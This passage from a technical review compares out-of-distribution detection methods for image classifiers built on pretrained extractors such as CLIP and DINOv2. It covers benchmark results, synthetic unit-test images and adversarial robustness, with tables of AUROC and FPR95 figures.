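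For these networks too, a linear probe worked better than fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. Fine-tuning lowered the ConvNeXt's result on NINCO from 95.4% to 88.8%. But with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, a fine-tuned ViT-L with a Mahalanobis score reached 97.9%, compared with 89.8% for a linear probe with the energy score. Fine-tuning may not account for all of that gain, because the two results used different scores.

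### A benchmark that doesn't saturate

Tests are often too easy for the newer extractors when the OOD images come from a different dataset. Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, therefore built OODDB, a benchmark that splits the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown. It covers textures, aerial photographs, scenes, 196 car models, and common objects in six styles, such as photographs and clip art. The common objects belong to the 100 classes that overlap least with ImageNet-1K.

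The table gives the average AUROC of frozen extractors when the training and test images share a style.

| Pretraining data | Extractor and score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | Supervised ResNet-101, normalised kNN | 72.0% |
| ImageNet-1K | DINO, kNN | 73.0% |
| ImageNet-21K | Supervised ViT-L, normalised kNN | 70.7% |
| ImageNet-21K | BiT, normalised kNN | 76.7% |
| 142 million images | DINOv2, kNN | 79.8% |

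More pretraining data didn't help by itself, since the ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-21K scored below both networks that used only ImageNet-1K. DINOv2 did best, but its FPR95 was still 66.7%, so it accepted two out of three images from unknown classes. Replacing the stored training images with ten cluster centres per class improved the AUROC to 81.5% and the FPR95 to 62.6%.

Cappio Borlino and colleagues also used CLIP's text network to compare each test image with the names of the ID classes instead of with training images. This worked well for common objects but poorly for textures, aerial views and car models, whose names gave the network less information.

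Text-based detection did clearly better when the training and test images had different styles. CLIP's text-based score reached 81.7% in these tests, compared with 72.2% for DINOv2 when the detector had training images in the five other styles. A detector that compares images may treat a familiar object as novel because it appears as a drawing, while a text-based score uses class names, which have no visual style.

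### Does the choice of score still matter?

Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of score matters less as extractors improve. On ImageNet-200, the gap between their two scores shrank from 9.3 points with the small DINOv3 to 0.5 with the large one. But Adaloglou and colleagues found large differences between scores with the largest CLIP, which is bigger than the large DINOv3. The table gives AUROCs, with the in-distribution data first in each pair.

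| Score | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 87.6% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 73.1% | 91.1% | 81.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 96.3% | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| Linear probe, energy | 96.3% | 99.1% | 90.4% |

With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, replacing the Mahalanobis score with the relative Mahalanobis score raised AUROC by 23 points on the same features. The agreement between scores on DINOv3 may therefore be specific to that network or to the two scores tested.

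Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 22 scores and found that the best one also depended on the kind of network. On convolutional networks trained from scratch, the energy and maximum-logit scores did best on near OOD, and scores based on the arrangement of the features caught up as the OOD images became less similar to the training images. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data.

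The method for choosing a score from the arrangement of the training features transferred between two kinds of convolutional network, but not to other types of network. On fine-tuned transformers and a set of 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist of scores did about as well as the method's shortlist of the same length. On linear probes over self-supervised networks, the method failed for far OOD. Anyone using frozen CLIP or DINO features therefore still needs to test several scores, ideally on examples of the novelty they expect.

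### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that scale can't fix detectors that use feature or confidence scores, because neither score measures novelty. Feature scores measure whether an image's features are unusual, and confidence scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which ID class to choose. Both kinds of detector can therefore miss a novel image that has typical features and gets a confident prediction, or flag a familiar image that has unusual features and leaves the classifier unsure.

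The underlying difficulty follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{p(\mathrm{OOD}\mid x)}{p(\mathrm{ID}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\mathrm{OOD})}{p(x\mid\mathrm{ID})}\cdot\frac{p(\mathrm{OOD})}{p(\mathrm{ID})}$$

ID data can be used to estimate *p*(*x* | ID), but not *p*(*x* | OOD). Suppose images have a single feature, with a mean of 0 for ID images, a mean of 2 for OOD images, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A detector that models the ID data perfectly uses the distance from 0 as its score and reaches an AUROC of 85.5%. A detector that treats higher values as more novel reaches 92.1%. But ID data alone can't establish that OOD images tend to have higher values, and if the OOD mean were −2, the second detector's AUROC would be 7.9%.

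Li and colleagues found the same dependence in real features. They took four ImageNet-1K classifiers, used the OOD images to find the most useful principal components, and applied the Mahalanobis score to those alone. AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the components that helped on one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a detector's builders couldn't choose them in advance.

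Confidence-based scores have a different weakness, because many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which makes a classifier unsure even though the images are in-distribution. These scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K images chosen to exclude ImageNet-1K's classes, with an AUROC of only about 60%. The classifiers tested included one built on the largest DINOv2 model. All the scores also performed at about chance on the "striped" class of Textures, but this example is less convincing because that class contains zebras, which are an ImageNet-1K class.

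To test whether scale helps, Li and colleagues compared twelve networks, from a ResNet-18 to the largest DINOv2. They trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features from each network. Its error on ImageNet-OOD fell slowly with scale and was still more than 5% for the largest DINOv2. The best of six ordinary scores did worse than the linear classifier on every network, but choosing components using OOD data removed much of the difference.

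They still accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. With MSP, FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 77.4% for a ResNet-50 and 56.2% for the largest DINOv2. Detection on ImageNet-OOD also improved suddenly among networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which they attribute to the OOD images coming from that dataset.

### How defenders can respond

A network may never learn the relevant features, especially if it is trained only on the in-distribution classes. For broadly pretrained extractors such as DINOv2, the more serious problem is that a detector can't determine which of their many features matter.

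The limits that Li and colleagues measured also concern only the features from the end of the network. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, looked for further information in the earlier layers of 38 frozen networks. Their method works as follows:

1. Average the features of each ID class at every layer, giving the class a typical route through the network.
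2. Train a small network on ID images to predict how far an image will be from its class's route at the next layer, given how far it is from the route now.
3. Add up the prediction errors for a test image across all the layers.
4. Remove the part of this total that an ordinary novelty score already predicts, and add 0.3 times the rest to that score.

Adding the extra information to the normalised Mahalanobis score lowered FPR95 in 131 of 152 comparisons, by 4.3 points on average. With kNN, the average reduction was 8.8 points. DINOv2 and two CLIP networks improved on all four benchmarks with kNN, by 13 points on average, so even their final features omit or obscure useful evidence. The method needs labelled ID images but no OOD examples. It helped least reliably on the hardest near-OOD tests for ImageNet.

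Better use of the final features may help too. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) split the features of an ImageNet vision transformer into a larger set of components, only a few of which are active for any image. When the classifier misclassified an OOD image as a plant pot, the image activated the components typical of plant pots, but more weakly than real plant pots did. A detector can learn this pattern from ID images alone, but a plain distance can miss it.

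Some apparently fundamental failures may also come from faulty benchmarks, like the mislabelled memos that Balachandran found.

None of these replies removes the problem that Bayes' rule reveals, because every detector built from ID data alone has to assume something about where anomalies will appear. That assumption can still be useful if it holds for the anomalies a system receives, and a better extractor can make it hold more often.

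### Which limits remain?

Scale has greatly reduced the need for fine-tuning when the ID data are varied everyday photographs. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned transformer reached 96.2% in 2021. The largest CLIP network reached 96.3% with frozen features and ID labels, and the large DINOv3 reached 94.3% without labels, using ReSCOPED. These networks have probably trained on many pictures of the supposedly novel objects, so the results are weaker evidence of how well they handle subjects that are rare on the web.

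The evidence is much weaker for new classes that closely resemble the known ones. On OODDB's tests within one style, fine-tuning raised DINOv2's average AUROC from 79.8% to 88.6%, so training on the ID classes still helped. Frozen DINOv2 also did poorly on most of the single-field datasets that Yang and colleagues tested. Barkley and colleagues didn't use such datasets when they compared DINOv3 sizes, so it is unknown whether the improvement they found would extend to an unseen type of colon tissue.

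When the test images came in a new style, fine-tuning raised DINOv2's AUROC from 71.3% to 74.8% but also worsened its FPR95 from 80.8% to 83.2%, because the features of some unknown objects moved closer to those of known ones. Cappio Borlino and colleagues raised the AUROC further, to 78.6%, by averaging the weights of the frozen and fine-tuned networks. On images in a familiar style, the averaged network scored 89.1%, slightly above the fine-tuned one. Averaging made detection considerably worse for the smaller networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K, so it is worth trying with a large extractor but can't be assumed to help.

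## Does the gain hold for artificial or deliberately altered images?

The OOD images discussed so far were mostly real photographs or scans. A detector in use may also receive blank or noisy images, for example when a camera fails or something covers the lens, and some systems will receive images altered to get past the detector. Pretrained features can help with blank and noisy images if the score suits the network, but ordinary pretraining gives almost no protection against deliberate changes.

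### Blank, striped and noisy images

Bitterwolf and colleagues released 17 sets of synthetic images alongside the photographs in NINCO. They call these sets OOD unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on separate parts of a program. Each set has 400 images with the sizes and file formats of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Some images are a single colour, some have broad stripes, and others are sharp or blurred noise or photographs with their pixels shuffled.

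A detector fails a test if its FPR95 is above 10%. Bitterwolf and colleagues count failures because an average can hide a serious fault. A detector that accepted every black image and rejected all the other synthetic ones would have an average FPR95 of only 6%, even though a broken camera might send it only black images.

The table shows seven of the tests for a ConvNeXt classifier with ImageNet-1K as the ID data. Each cell gives FPR95 (%) without ImageNet-21K pretraining, then with it. The cosine score compares an image's feature vector with each class mean by direction only.

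| Synthetic images | MSP | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 → 0 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 0 |
| White | 0 → 0 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 0 |
| Shades of grey | 0 → 0 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 0 |
| One random colour | 0 → 0 | 100 → 2.8 | 0 → 0 |
| Horizontal stripes | 60.5 → 13.5 | 87.5 → 0 | 27.5 → 0 |
| Blurred noise | 0.8 → 2.2 | 27.5 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Two-valued noise | 0 → 0 | 100 → 42.5 | 0 → 0 |

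Pretraining helped all three scores, but the Mahalanobis score still accepted every black, white and grey image. It did well on images of a single random colour, so a test with only random colours would not have revealed the problem.

Other networks showed the same weakness. The Mahalanobis score, the relative Mahalanobis score and ViM each failed two or more tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers, although the relative Mahalanobis score had been among the most dependable on NINCO's photographs. With one vision transformer, pretrained on CLIP's task and then on a large part of ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis score failed 16 of the 17 tests, while MSP and kNN passed them all.

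The best detector on NINCO's photographs, which used a Mahalanobis score on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, also passed all 17 tests on synthetic images. But a good result on photographs doesn't guarantee one on synthetic images. A large CLIP network that compared images with class names, with no training on ImageNet, did poorly on NINCO's photographs, accepting 67.1% of them, yet it also passed all 17 tests.

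### Why a black image can look familiar

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein trace many of these failures to short feature vectors, which flat images tend to produce. An invented example shows how a short vector can get a low novelty score. Suppose a network has 1,024 features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and every class mean is 0.5 or −0.5 in each feature. Each feature of a typical ID image then contributes about 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance from its class mean, for a total of about 1,024. A black image that barely activates the network has features close to zero, and each contributes only about 0.25. Its squared distance is about 256, so the detector rates it as more normal than almost any real photograph.

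Dividing each vector by its length removes this problem, because no vector can then be close to zero. It eliminated every failure on three networks that had failed up to 14 of the 17 tests. The cosine score also ignores length, which probably explains its good results in the table. On photographs, however, the cosine score can do much worse than the Mahalanobis score. On NINCO, the best vision transformer had an FPR95 of 46.0% with the cosine score and 27.5% with the Mahalanobis score.

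### The effect of fine-tuning

In their study of vision transformers, Müller and Hein found that ImageNet-21K pretraining with a Mahalanobis score gave the best results on NINCO but often failed the synthetic tests. The table groups their results for transformers with 16-pixel patches pretrained on ImageNet-21K and gives the lowest and highest value in each group.

| Score and training | Networks | FPR95 on NINCO | Synthetic tests failed, of 17 |
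|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit, after fine-tuning | 54 | 43.3–61.7% | 0–1 |
| Mahalanobis, lower learning rate, more weight decay | 14 | 28.5–41.9% | 0–1 |
| Mahalanobis, lower learning rate, less weight decay | 13 | 29.6–51.1% | 0–13 |
| Mahalanobis, higher learning rate | 27 | 30.9–52.3% | 6–17 |
| Mahalanobis, before fine-tuning | 27 | 38.6–86.8% | 11–17 |

Every network fine-tuned at the higher learning rate, including some of the most accurate classifiers, failed at least six tests with the Mahalanobis score. The maximum-logit score failed only one test across all 54 networks, though it did worse on photographs. NINCO results alone would not have revealed the Mahalanobis failures. The best network at the higher learning rate accepted 30.9% of NINCO's photographs, close to the best result at the lower rate, but failed ten synthetic tests.

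The last row of the table suggests that Müller and Hein's explanation, that a low learning rate preserves useful structure in the features, can't fully account for the synthetic tests. Before fine-tuning, each of the 27 networks failed at least 11 tests, so gentle fine-tuning must have created the ability to reject these images rather than preserved it. Changes in the lengths of the feature vectors might be responsible, but the study did not measure them.

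The result is a warning for anyone using a frozen extractor with a Mahalanobis score, because some of these networks detected unfamiliar photographs fairly well before fine-tuning but failed to flag most of the synthetic images. The synthetic tests take little work to run, and a simple check on the range of pixel values could also catch black and single-colour frames before they reach the network.

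### Deliberate changes to an image

An adversarial change is a small alteration to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, chosen to make a model give the wrong answer. It can work because a network combines many inputs, typically about 150,000 colour values for an ImageNet network. Suppose one feature is a weighted sum of these values, with weights of equal size and mixed signs. Slight random changes to every value mostly cancel out, but changes of the same size that all push the feature in one direction move it about 390 times as far. Real networks are more complicated, but small coordinated changes can move their features a long way too.

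*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) tested vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 with a Mahalanobis score, the approach Fort and colleagues had used to reach an AUROC of 96%. In one example, a CIFAR-10 image had a novelty score of about 2,800, typical for that dataset. A small alteration lowered the score to about 600, well within the range of CIFAR-100 images.

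An image can be deliberately altered to mislead either the classifier or the detector. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers often fail to distinguish these cases. If someone alters a photograph of a cat so that a classifier labels it a dog, the image still shows a familiar class, so it isn't OOD by the usual definition. A detector that flagged the alteration might still be useful. Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 detectors on images altered to mislead the classifier, which is an easier test than images altered to mislead the detector itself. They rated none of the detectors fully robust, but rated the Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis scores partly robust.

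### How much do pretrained detectors lose?

In *Killing it with Zero-Shot*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) tested alterations designed to fool the detector. Their detector, much like DN2, used a kNN score on frozen features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They then replaced the ordinary network with a robustly pretrained one. Robust pretraining typically includes altered images in the training data, so that the network learns to give the same answer despite small changes.

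The alterations changed each colour value by at most 1.6% of its range on small images and 0.8% on larger ones. The table gives AUROC (%) for eight of the nine datasets under the stronger of the study's two standard attacks.

| Dataset | Ordinary network, original images | Ordinary network, altered images | Robust network, original images | Robust network, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9 | 0.0 | 89.7 | 60.6 |
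| CIFAR-100 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 88.4 | 60.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 96.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.7 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 85.9 |
| MVTec AD | 74.8 | 0.0 | 71.6 | 28.8 |
| Head CT scans | 90.9 | 0.0 | 89.0 | 75.6 |
| Brain MRI scans | 82.3 | 0.0 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Covid-19 images | 92.2 | 14.1 | 72.1 | 54.8 |

An AUROC of zero means that every normal image got a higher novelty score than every anomaly, which is far worse than guessing. This was possible because Mirzaei and colleagues altered both groups, making normal images look novel and anomalies look normal. Altering only the anomalies would do less damage than the table shows.

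The test also assumes that the attacker knows how the detector works. This is partly realistic for a frozen public network, since anyone can download the same weights. But the attacker would still need some knowledge of the stored training features, which a hospital or factory could keep private.

More elaborate detectors built on ordinary pretrained features were just as vulnerable. The mean-shifted contrastive method, which fine-tunes on normal images, fell from 97.2% to 0.7% on CIFAR-10. PatchCore, which compares images patch by patch, fell from 99.6% to 4.8% on MVTec AD. Both techniques improve detection on ordinary images, but neither provided any real protection here.

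### Does robust pretraining keep the advantage?

The robust network kept much of its performance on altered images but usually did worse on original ones, by widely varying amounts. AUROC on original images fell by about two to six points on five of the eight datasets and by 20 points on the Covid-19 images. It rose by three points on handwritten digits and slightly on Fashion-MNIST. A loss on ordinary photographs fits the results of Krumpl and colleagues, in which less accurate classifiers, often trained on altered images, also tended to be worse at detection.

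Robust pretraining did not make every detector usable under attack. On MVTec AD, AUROC on altered images was 28.8%, still far below chance. This is probably partly because the detector compares whole images, which works poorly for small defects even without an attack. A patch-level detector on robust features might do better, but Mirzaei and colleagues did not test one.

*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) introduced PrincipaLS, a defence for one-class detectors, and reported that it improved seven detectors under eight kinds of attack. Mirzaei and colleagues compared their method with PrincipaLS. On original CIFAR-10 images, the robust network scored 89.7% and PrincipaLS 57.7%. On altered images, they scored 60.6% and 29.6%. The robust network also scored higher on the other seven datasets in the table, with and without alterations.

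These results suggest that pretraining keeps its advantage under attack if the pretraining is robust. They don't establish how much of the lead comes from ImageNet, because PrincipaLS also uses a different detection method. A fairer comparison would be to train the same ResNet-18 robustly on the normal images alone and apply the same kNN score.

The protection is weaker when the normal data are varied and the anomalies resemble them. Mirzaei and colleagues also treated whole datasets as normal, without labels, and tested the robust network under the weaker of the two attacks:

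| Normal data | OOD data | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Street numbers | 84.3% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | 87.0% | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Street numbers | 70.0% | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 26.8% |

Robust features still separated handwritten digits from photographs after the alterations, probably because the two differ too much for a small change to make them look alike. When the OOD data were similar photographs, the detector did worse than chance. On original images, it scored 64.6% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, far below the 96% that fine-tuned transformers reach on the same pair, although those networks are much larger and use class labels.

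Even the better results apply only to the attacks that the researchers tried. According to Lorenz and colleagues, attackers keep adapting to each new defence, and methods that protect against altered ID images often struggle with altered OOD images. They recommend testing every OOD detector on a standard set of altered images to reveal its limits, but they don't regard resistance to attacks designed around a particular defence as the main goal of OOD detection. A laboratory that worries about misfiled slides may reasonably accept vulnerability to such attacks, but a service that screens images uploaded by strangers has much more reason to test for it.
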